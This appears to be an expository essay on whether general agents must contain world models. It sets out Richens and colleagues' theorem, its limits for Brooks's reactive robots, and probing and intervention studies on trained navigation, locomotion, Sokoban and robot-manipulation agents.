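The environment is a set of situations, or states. When the agent acts, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and the action. For example, pushing a sticky door might open it 70 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of all these probabilities, with a limit on how wrong they can be. Such estimates predict the results of actions, so they are a world model in the sense defined earlier.

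The environment has to meet four conditions:

- It has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions.
- The probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other by some series of actions.
- The agent always observes the complete state.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. For simplicity, Richens and colleagues assume that it never chooses at random. A goal can be to reach a state immediately, at the next step or eventually. It can also be a sequence of such sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

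The agent may fall short of the best possible agent, but only by an amount set by its failure rate, δ. If the best agent would reach a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.25, this agent must reach it with probability at least 0.6. The limit applies to every goal up to depth n. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained, or about whether its preferences are consistent.

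### How a choice between goals reveals a probability

If repairs often fail, the maintenance robot does better to look for the engineer, so its choice is evidence of how likely a repair is to work. The proof uses choices that depend on only one unknown probability.

Suppose an observer wants to find out how often the sticky door opens, and gives a robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can beep and then have the door open at most six times in ten pushes, or flash a lamp and then have the door open more than six times in ten pushes. After the beep or the flash, the robot only has to keep returning to the door and pushing it, which it can always do because every state is reachable. Chance decides how often the door opens, so the robot's first action amounts to a prediction of whether it will open more than six times. The observer then repeats the test with other numbers in place of six.

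| Number in the question | Chance of at most that many openings | Chance of more | Better bet |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

A robot that always takes the better bet switches from "more" to "at most" when the number reaches 7. Seven openings in ten pushes is a rate of 0.7, the door's true probability of opening. Asking similar questions about every action in every state produces a complete world model.

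A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the worse bet if that bet's chance of winning is at least half that of the better one. In the table, the worse bet meets this condition at 6 and 7 but not at 5 or 8. The switch may therefore come at 6, 7 or 8, and the observer's estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

The robot needs hardly any memory for these bets, only enough to record that it has already beeped or flashed. The information about the door is in how its choice depends on the goal. The robot therefore has part of a model with almost no memory, whereas the one in the corridor with the two lamps needed memory but no model.

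The proof relies on the agent's answers to questions about odds, and a robot that can bet correctly on whether a door will open more than six times in ten obviously has information about how often it opens. The result could seem too easy for that reason, but a general agent should be able to handle such bets along with everything else, and the maintenance robot faces a practical version of one. The theorem is less informative about agents that are good at many ordinary tasks but have never had to compare such odds.

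### How accurate the model has to be

Let P be the true probability and P̂ the observer's estimate. The latest version of the paper gives this limit on the error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table shows the limit for an event with a probability of 0.5.

| Depth of goals (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest possible error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
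| 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |

An error limit of 0.71 is useless, because always guessing 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. At a depth of 51, the agent must have a reasonable model of common events, but it can still lack information about rare ones. If a push tips the robot over one time in a hundred, the error limit with no failures is about 0.02, which is larger than the probability itself, so the estimate may be zero.

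Richens and colleagues stress that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. This holds only if the failure rate stays below some fixed level as the goals get longer, which it won't if the agent's mistakes accumulate. Suppose that poor choices reduce an agent's chance of success by 5 per cent at each sub-goal. After n sub-goals it has 0.95ⁿ of the best possible chance. If the probability being estimated is 0.5, the limit on the model's error falls to 0.27 at around 20 sub-goals, then rises for longer goals.

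Cifuentes (2026) proved in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that simpler bets are enough. The robot bets either that the door will open on several pushes in a row or that it will stay shut on several in a row. For the sticky door, the chance of six openings in a row is 0.118, the chance of seven is 0.082, and the chance of two failures in a row is 0.09. A robot that bets correctly therefore prefers six openings to two failures, but two failures to seven openings. Both choices are correct only if the door's chance of opening on each push is between about 0.68 and 0.71.

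Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below 0.5. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin before every bet would pick the better bet half the time. This would keep its failure rate at 0.5 or less, but nobody could learn anything about the door from its choices.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, then recovered a model from each agent's choices. The table gives the average error.

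| Depth of goals | After 500 steps of training | After 10,000 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

More training improved the result a great deal, but goals deeper than 50 hardly did. By that point the method had probably recovered most of what the agents had learned, including their mistakes. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's premise, but the method still worked because they did well on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) later proved that a low average failure rate on a suitable set of goals is enough, even for agents that choose at random.

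The experiment is weak evidence about Brooks's claim, because every agent in it built an explicit model from its random steps and used that model to plan. The experiment shows that the method can recover such a model from the agents' choices alone, but not that agents trained without a model acquire one.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

However, Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only the immediate outcome of its next action, nobody can infer any limit on the probabilities from its choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

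Suppose a robot can push or kick the door, and its goal is to have the door open at the next step. To choose correctly, it needs only to identify which action is more likely to work. Pushing is a perfect choice whether both actions work 10 per cent of the time or both work 90 per cent of the time. An observer who sees the robot push can conclude that pushing is at least as likely to work as kicking, but not how likely either is to work. The policy therefore contains a ranking of the actions but no prediction of what they will do.

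Allen's avoid layer was close to this kind of agent, since it responded to nearby obstacles and had no longer-term goal. Brooks had good reason to think such a layer needed no model, and the second proof supports him. The theorem requires a model only when an agent must achieve several goals over a longer period.

### Checking the robots

If the theorem's proof is valid, no robot can refute it, but Brooks's robots can show whether its premises describe real machines and whether robots that come closer to meeting those premises tend to have models.

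People can walk through an office without violating the condition that probabilities never change, provided that their positions are part of the state or that they appear at random with a fixed frequency. A closed passage or a patch of new carpet does violate it, because it changes what an action does, unless the description of the state covers that as well. Brooks's laboratory deliberately ran its robots where such changes happened. These changes do not make it any easier to do without a model. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that adapts well to enough different changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

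Real robots don't strictly meet the condition that every state is reachable, because a robot that tips over, falls down the stairs or runs out of power can't leave the state it has entered. The condition is still a fair approximation for trials without accidents. But the proof depends on unlimited chances to go back to the door, and much of what Allen's avoid layer did was prevent accidents that would end those chances.

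None of the robots met the theorem's condition that the agent observes the complete state. Allen had only twelve distance readings, Genghis could not sense what was behind it, and Herbert and Toto could each get the same readings in different places.

Most of the robots also had their goals built in. This is a more serious mismatch, because the proof relies on changing an agent's goal and observing how its choice changes. An observer could not have given Herbert any goal other than fetching cans.

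| Robot | Goals that someone could give it | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | None, because it picked its own destinations | No |
| Genghis | None, because it always followed people | No |
| Herbert | None, because it always fetched cans | No, but its door rules depended on the floor plan |
| Polly | None beyond accepting a tour | Yes |
| Toto | Any landmark it had met | Yes |

Nobody compared these robots' performance with the best that any controller could have achieved with the same body, so their failure rates, as the theorem defines them, are unknown.

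Toto comes closest to being a general agent. It could even handle a simple either-or goal, since it headed for the nearest landmark when several were active. In the loop of four landmarks used earlier, the distances were 4 metres from A to B, 3 from B to C, 2 from C to D and 6 from D to A. If an observer activates both neighbours of whichever landmark Toto is at, it heads for B from A, for C from B and for D from C. The observer can rank all four distances from these three choices, without looking at Toto's map.

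Even so, the theorem doesn't cover Toto, because Toto accepted single destinations, not sequences, and the formula sets no limit on the error at a depth of one. The second proof doesn't cover it either, because that proof concerns goals for the next step and Toto's destinations could be many steps away.

Polly complicates the pattern, since it had a map although it did only one job. The theorem allows specialised agents to have models, so this doesn't contradict it. Polly needed its map to work out which office it was passing, because it could not observe its position directly. Toto had the same difficulty because the walls around it were similar, so it may have needed its map to find its position as well as to accept many goals.

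Five robots from one laboratory could not settle the matter even if they fitted the pattern perfectly. The same people chose each robot's task and decided whether to give it a map, so the pattern partly reflects their judgement about what each task required. A better test would be to build two versions of one robot, give only one of them many goals, and use a learning method to find both controllers. An observer could then try to recover a model from each controller.

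### When the agent cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to learn if it could observe only part of its environment. All of Brooks's robots were limited in this way, so extensions of the theorem to partial observation matter most here.

Cifuentes proved that his version of the theorem holds even if every state produces the same sensor reading. He called this result somewhat counterintuitive and explained how it is possible. A robot that moves at random in a building will eventually push the sticky door as many times as necessary, without ever detecting it. So it can reach the goals in the proof by making the right bet at the start and then moving at random. The bet requires information about the door, but the robot doesn't need to be able to find the door on purpose.

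If the robot's sensors always give the same reading, that information cannot come from them, so a designer would have to supply it. The theorem is about what a policy contains, however it got there, so it does not show that such a robot could learn a model by itself.

The extension depends on two assumptions that fit Brooks's robots badly. One is that goals refer to the true state of the world, so a robot can succeed without detecting that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if goals refer to observations instead. If all sensor readings are the same, no action affects them, and the robot can be perfect with no information about the world. Herbert's task was partly defined by observations, because its hand closed on whatever broke its infrared beam, whether or not it was a can.

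The other assumption is that time doesn't matter. A robot moving at random may take days to reach a door ten times. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. Speed mattered for Herbert because its chips came loose about every 15 minutes.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that has to succeed across a whole family of environments and observes only its own trajectory (what it has sensed and done so far). Nobody tells it which environment it is in, so any information it has about that must be in its memory. For instance, a robot that might be in a building with sticky doors or one with smooth doors has to remember how its earlier pushes went. The paper examines what such an agent must store, and what further conditions would let someone decode from its memory how the environment responds to actions. Without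 those conditions, an agent can have the necessary information in a form from which nobody can recover a model.

This challenges purely reactive control more directly than the original theorem does. In a fully observed environment, a designer can put all the information about the world into a fixed policy, but an agent that must discover which of several environments it is in cannot rely only on its current readings. However, the challenge is to the claim that a robot needs no internal state. Brooks did not make that claim, and he allowed his robots memory.

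### Containing a model and consulting one

Two robots could make the same bets on the sticky door in different ways. One stores the number 0.7 and uses it to calculate the chances for each bet. The other stores only a list of answers: "more" for every number up to 6, and "at most" from 7 upwards. An observer would recover the same probability from either robot's choices, so both policies determine a model, even though only the first robot uses one.

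The difference shows when something changes, as with Toto's map and the signposts that could have replaced it. If someone oils the door so that it opens 90 per cent of the time, the first robot needs one new number, while the second needs new answers for 7 and 8.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. The version in the conference proceedings was titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), and the later title replaces "need" with "contain". The later title describes the proof better, although the later text still calls learning a world model necessary.

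The huge number of goals a general agent could be given makes a reusable model a sensible design but doesn't prove that the agent has one. By Cifuentes's count, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a robot could not store an answer for each. But Chapman's reply to Ginsberg applies here too, since a compact rule might exploit what many goals have in common without having a separate part that predicts what actions do.

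An agent can also consult a model without its behaviour revealing an accurate one. Shakey's planner read its model before every plan, but if someone had secretly moved a block, Shakey's choices would have reflected the block's old position. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with an accurate model may also plan so badly that its choices don't reflect the model.

The observer therefore has to establish separately that the agent succeeds. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent does badly in its real environment, someone can construct an incorrect model in which the same behaviour would count as good. If a robot switches its bet at 4, its choices alone don't show whether it is betting well on a door that opens 40 per cent of the time or badly on one that opens 70 per cent of the time.

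*What Capable Agents Must Know* points out another limit of the recovered model. The model's probabilities describe what would follow an action, but not what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. If a push fails to open the door, knowing that kicks work 80 per cent of the time doesn't settle whether a kick would have worked just then. The door might have been locked, or the push might have been too weak. Settling it takes further assumptions about the causes behind the probabilities.

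Brooks had anticipated part of this argument. He wrote in *Intelligence without Representation* that an extremist might say his robots did have representations, but only implicit ones. He granted that someone could define a way to read a robot's numbers and connections as descriptions of the world, but he was unhappy calling these representations because they differed from the standard kind in too many ways.

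For an agent that meets the premises, the theorem strengthens the extremist's case. The observer can't choose a convenient interpretation, because the recovered probabilities have to match the real environment within a known error. Brooks could still reply that he objected to separate models that a program has to build and keep up to date, which the theorem doesn't require.

Richens and colleagues go further and conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, which they say removes a key reason for avoiding explicit models. They are right that a designer can't do without information about how the world works. But Brooks also objected to explicit models because they took so much computing time to build, and the theorem doesn't consider computing time. Engineers also still distinguish between learning a policy directly from demonstrations and learning a world model for planning,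 as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) does.

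## What controllers trained without a built-in model turn out to contain

Two of the explanations for why Brooks's approach stalled are that the controllers were designed by hand and that they lacked world models. Training helps to separate these explanations. In model-free training, a program adjusts a neural network's connections so that the network earns more reward or imitates examples more closely, without a separate, built-in part that predicts the environment. If the trained network acts competently, researchers can look inside it for a model that formed during training.

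Designers still supply some knowledge, because they train many of these networks in a simulator, which is itself a detailed model of the world. But the robot no longer uses the simulator once it starts work.

### Walking on ground the robot cannot see

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) describes a four-legged robot that could cross rough natural ground without cameras. Its controller received readings only from joint sensors and an inertial unit, which measures how the body turns and accelerates. None of these sensors can detect a step before a foot touches it. But if a foot that would land 50 centimetres below the hip on flat ground lands at 40, the robot is probably standing on something about 10 centimetres high, and the other feet may soon meet it too. Brooks had wired one response of this kind into Genghis, which lifted a leg higher on the next step if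 that leg had met resistance.

A robot can draw such conclusions only if it keeps a record of recent readings. According to *SleepWalking* (2026), a more recent paper on blind walking, the 2020 controller learned how to use its record from a teacher network, which had practised in simulation with information no real robot has, such as the exact shape of the ground. A student network then learned to reproduce the teacher's actions from a history of body readings alone, so it had to extract from that history whatever those actions depended on. A similar controller that Ashish Kumar and colleagues described in 2021 used only about the last half second of readings.

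Designs differ in whether they explicitly estimate the terrain. *SleepWalking* mentions a two-legged robot that climbed real stairs without an explicit terrain model, after practising on simulated stairs of many shapes. Another controller has an estimator that turns the robot's history into a compact description of the terrain and an estimate of the robot's speed, and passes both to the policy. Since the two-legged robot managed without one, blind walking doesn't require an explicit estimator.

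Blind walking does seem to require memory. A description of the ground underfoot is not yet a world model, because it covers only the present. But the policy probably contains a partial, implicit model, since a foot can land "too early" only in comparison with what the command to lower it would normally produce. These results do not show how far ahead the policy predicts, if it does so at all.

Engineers have since added vision. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) presents a controller that uses cameras and lasers to sense the ground ahead, but falls back on body sensing when dust, fog or water makes their readings misleading. Training also produced this fallback, without a hand-written rule for when to disregard vision. Four robots with this controller explored more than 1,700 metres of tunnels, caves and urban passages in a DARPA competition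 without a fall.

### Crossing a house blind

A walking robot needs to know only about the ground near its feet, but finding a way through a building depends on its whole layout. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained simulated agents to reach a given point in an unfamiliar house, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. The agents could not see or feel the walls and sensed only how far they had moved and turned. At each step they could go forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. Their memory was a list of numbers that the network updated at every step, and nothing in its design resembled a map.

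After training for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned buildings, the agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of trials in new ones. They scored 62.9 per cent for efficiency, which is the shortest possible route length divided by the actual length, with failures counted as zero. The researchers compared them with a hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets. When the researchers supplied the better direction, left or right, at every wall, the rule reached every goal but scored only 46 per cent for efficiency.

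The agents relied heavily on memory. An agent cannot even detect a collision from a single reading, because it has to register that it tried to move and stayed in place. When Wijmans and colleagues limited a trained agent to its latest reading, it almost never succeeded. Its performance improved as they lengthened its memory, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. This test is somewhat unfair because the agent had never trained with a short memory. Agents that had done so performed better, but even those with a 256-step memory did not match an agent with no limit.

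To find out what the memory contained, the researchers gave an agent's final memory to a second agent and had it make the same journey. The second agent scored 85.0 per cent for efficiency. It took short cuts, sometimes through places where the first agent had never been, and did as well on the return journey. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 13 points lower, so the transplanted memory accounted for only about 13 points of the improvement over the first agent's 62.9.

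A list of past movements would help little with a short cut, so the memory evidently held some information about where the floor was free, which makes it a partial, implicit model of the house. An agent doesn't always have to build such a model as it goes. Agents trained in just one house, with fixed coordinates, memorized the shortest paths. They succeeded every time in that house but always failed elsewhere. Their connections stored facts about one building, as Herbert's door rules did.

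### What a probe can find

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network, called a probe, to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory. The drawn plans overlapped the real ones by an average of 32.5 per cent. The overlap was 12.5 per cent for plans drawn from the memory of an untrained network, with random connections, that had followed the same routes.

One objection is that a probe can find information the controller never uses. The agent's position enters the memory at every step, so traces of its path will probably remain there whether or not they affect its choices. If the probe has learned from other buildings that corridors have two parallel walls, it can also add a second wall beside a path that ran along the first. The plan it draws then comes partly from the memory and partly from what the probe learned in other buildings.

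Wijmans and colleagues also tested agents with a depth camera. A plan decoded from the memory of an untrained network had an overlap of 42.9 per cent with the real layout, slightly more than the 40.1 per cent from a trained agent. A different score favoured the trained agent, by 61.8 per cent to 53.1, and they concluded that the evidence was not convincing either way. An untrained network can't be using a map for anything, so a decoded plan of that quality is no evidence that the trained agent uses one. Agents that can see may also have less need for a detailed map, because the camera supplies the details as they go.

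A milder form of the same objection applies to the transplanted memories. The second agent was also a kind of probe, because it had learned during its own training to use the memories it received. Its shortcuts show that the information was in the memories and could guide movement, but not that the first agent had used it in the same way.

Researchers can test whether a controller uses the information found inside it by interfering with its network. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, switched off single neurons in agents that navigated by sight, and the agents' behaviour changed dramatically. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained an agent that saw only the nine squares around it. It reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 new mazes. When they disturbed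 the parts of its memory that best matched the shape of its routes, its success rate halved and its paths doubled in length.

Damage of this kind shows that the agent depends on those parts, but not what it uses them for. Removing a car's fuel pump stops the car, but the pump doesn't represent the road. A more informative test is to insert false information and check whether the agent then acts as if it were true.

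### A plan inside a Sokoban player

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on an agent that plays Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. It can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the puzzle unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board, so it doesn't need to remember hidden places, but it has to avoid mistakes that later moves can't undo. Kirsh expected control by the present situation to fail at tasks with this requirement.

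The agent had learned from reward alone, over 250 million moves, and had no separate predictor. Its network has a patch of memory for each square of the board and updates these patches several times before each move. Bush and colleagues trained simple probes, with 160 adjustable numbers each, to read from a square's patch whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the picture of the board, so the agent had done most of the computation needed to predict the pushes.

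When the researchers drew the predicted pushes as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when they ran into an obstacle. If the agent had to stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes improved during those steps.

To test whether the agent followed these routes, the researchers built puzzles with a short solution and a longer one. The agent normally took the short one. They then altered its memory by adding the pattern that the probe decoded as "never" to squares along the short route, and the pattern for a step or push in the direction of the longer route to the start of that route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the longer route. As a control, they added patterns from untrained probes.

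| Layer of the network | Agent's own route: real pattern | Control | Box's route: real pattern | Control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control results varied widely between random patterns, but the real patterns did better in every case. The researchers marked only the first square of the detour, so the agent had to fill in the rest. This is good evidence that it uses the routes as plans.

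An agent can have a plan without having a model, since a list of intended moves need not contain any information about what the moves do. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for that information in the connections of a similar agent. They found that a mark for "push right" on one square tends to produce the same mark on the next square to the right, which is where the box would be after the push. When the route meets a wall or other obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps. The connections therefore record how each push changes a box's position, and Taufeeque and colleagues call this part of a learned transition model.

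The researchers also measured how much the agent needed the stored routes. Each layer's memory has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. When they repeatedly erased the old contents of the 59 channels that held routes, the rate of solved puzzles fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 route channels chosen at random, and the rate fell by 41.3 per cent.

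This agent therefore has an implicit model and depends on it. It is a less clear example of a model arising from nothing, because its network has a patch of memory for every square, which already suits a game on a grid. Bush and colleagues reported signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a second game, but left open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. The experiments also do not prove that every good Sokoban player must plan. They do show that "model-free" describes how engineers trained an agent and does not reliably indicate whether the agent contains a model.

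### Real homes, with and without a map

Researchers test simulated agents in buildings much like the ones the agents practise in. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) compares three methods of finding an object in six real homes, with 60 trials per method. The classical method builds a map and follows hand-written rules for exploring. The modular method also builds a map but uses learned parts. The end-to-end method is a single trained network that turns camera images into movements.

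| Method | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classical, with a map | 78% | 80% |
| Modular, with a map | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end, without a built-in map | 77% | 23% |

The end-to-end network performed very badly in the real homes, but the lack of a map can't be the whole reason, since the same network had almost matched the others in simulation. Real camera images differ from simulated ones in many small ways. A map of free floor and obstacles leaves out most of those differences, while a network that acts directly on images is exposed to all of them. The explicit map helped at least partly because it separated perception from the choice of action.

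End-to-end robots have improved since then. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied a fast-moving real robot over 262 trials. They found elements of the layout and "somewhat precise plans over a limited horizon" in its memory, and found that it had learned realistic dynamics, which let it forecast its own motion. This extends the findings about implicit models to a physical robot, though evidence from probes alone would again leave open how much the robot uses these models.

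Naver Labs Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation* shows an end-to-end robot slowing down to get through a cluttered passage, while a robot with a map hits a high chair. The second robot's laser scanned only one level and missed the upper part of the chair, so the collision is better evidence of the laser's limits than of a problem with maps. The demonstration is also a single episode from the developer.

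*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies efficient spatial mapping as a particular difficulty for end-to-end learning, because the network has to discover for itself how to combine views from different positions. The paper proposes a memory better suited to spatial information, but notes that others have begun to add explicit mapping for use on real robots. A network may therefore be able to learn an implicit map and still do better with an explicit one.

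### Acting with and without a predicted future

The same choice arises for robots that handle objects. A vision-language-action policy starts from a network trained on images and text, and turns a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the table" into movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that a world-action model starts from a network trained on video and predicts future images as well as movements. The vision-language-action policy may contain an implicit model, while the world-action model has an explicit one whenever it generates future images and consults them before acting.

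Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that a robot can learn what to do from images and text, but not how to move. They say a direct policy can carry a drink can to a picture of a named singer, but can't untie a shoelace if nobody has demonstrated it. Their predictive model made more than twice as much progress as leading direct policies on new tasks and in new surroundings. The progress measure includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it is not a success rate, and the figure comes from NVIDIA, which developed the model. The two kinds of policy were also trained differently, so prediction may not be the only reason for the gap.

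Prediction still takes a lot of computation, as Brooks complained. Ye and colleagues had to make their model 38 times faster before it could control a robot at about seven decisions a second.

*iWAM* (Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues, 2026) makes a more closely matched comparison between two policies built on the same video network. The first generates a predicted future and works out which movements would lead to it. The second acts on the network's internal activity for the current image alone. Both therefore contain whatever the video network has learned about how scenes change, but only the first uses a prediction. Neither is a vision-language-action policy.

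*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compares a direct policy of that type with and without a world model, leaving the policy unchanged. With the model, the policy proposes eight possible actions, and the model picks the one whose predicted result looks best.

| Test | Without consulting a prediction | With a prediction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kapoor and colleagues: three new tasks in simulation | 9.2% | 96.7% |
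| Kapoor and colleagues: three new tasks on a real robot | 13.3% | 80.0% |
| *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*: sixteen main tasks | 65% | 77% |
| *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*: new variants of familiar objects | 25% | 49% |
| *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*: new objects or motions | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The differences that Kapoor and colleagues found may be too large to take at face value. The policy without a prediction failed every trial of two of the simulated tasks, perhaps partly because that design suited the training data poorly. On a different set of tasks, the design with prediction did only slightly better than the one without. It scored 98.5 per cent against 97.6 under familiar conditions, and 54.4 per cent against 51.3 after the researchers changed the objects, positions or instructions.

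*Fast-WAM* (2026), which introduced the design without a prediction, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Skipping the prediction when acting reduced performance only a little, while leaving video out of the training reduced it much more. The results are compatible if a policy can learn from video how to act in familiar situations and needs a prediction mainly in unfamiliar ones. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the prediction doesn't have to be a finished picture. Their own method takes information about a possible future from a single pass through the video network, and it came close to the full method's success rate in simulation with about a sixth of the delay.

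Comparisons between whole systems are less consistent, and predicting the future evidently does not make a policy better by itself. In *XGenAct* (2026), after training on the same set of tasks, a new predictive policy succeeded in 52 per cent of trials and π0.5, a direct policy from the company Physical Intelligence, in 26 per cent. But two other predictive policies managed only 12 and 14 per cent. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a predictive policy reached 75.1 per cent on a real robot, compared with 61.4 for π0.5, but it had reached only 43.4 before an extra round of training with feedback from a world model.

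Probing has not shown why the better predictive policies succeed. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reports that such policies often have more internal activity related to the future than direct ones, and disturb fewer irrelevant objects. It describes this evidence as associative, not causal, so the activity may not cause the good performance.

The tests with eight proposals give better evidence about cause, because the policy stays the same and only the choice between its proposals changes. An untrained predictor in the same role did worse than the policy alone, so the benefit came from what the world model had learned. On new objects and motions, though, the policy rarely proposed anything that would work, and even perfect prediction can't help when all eight proposals would fail.
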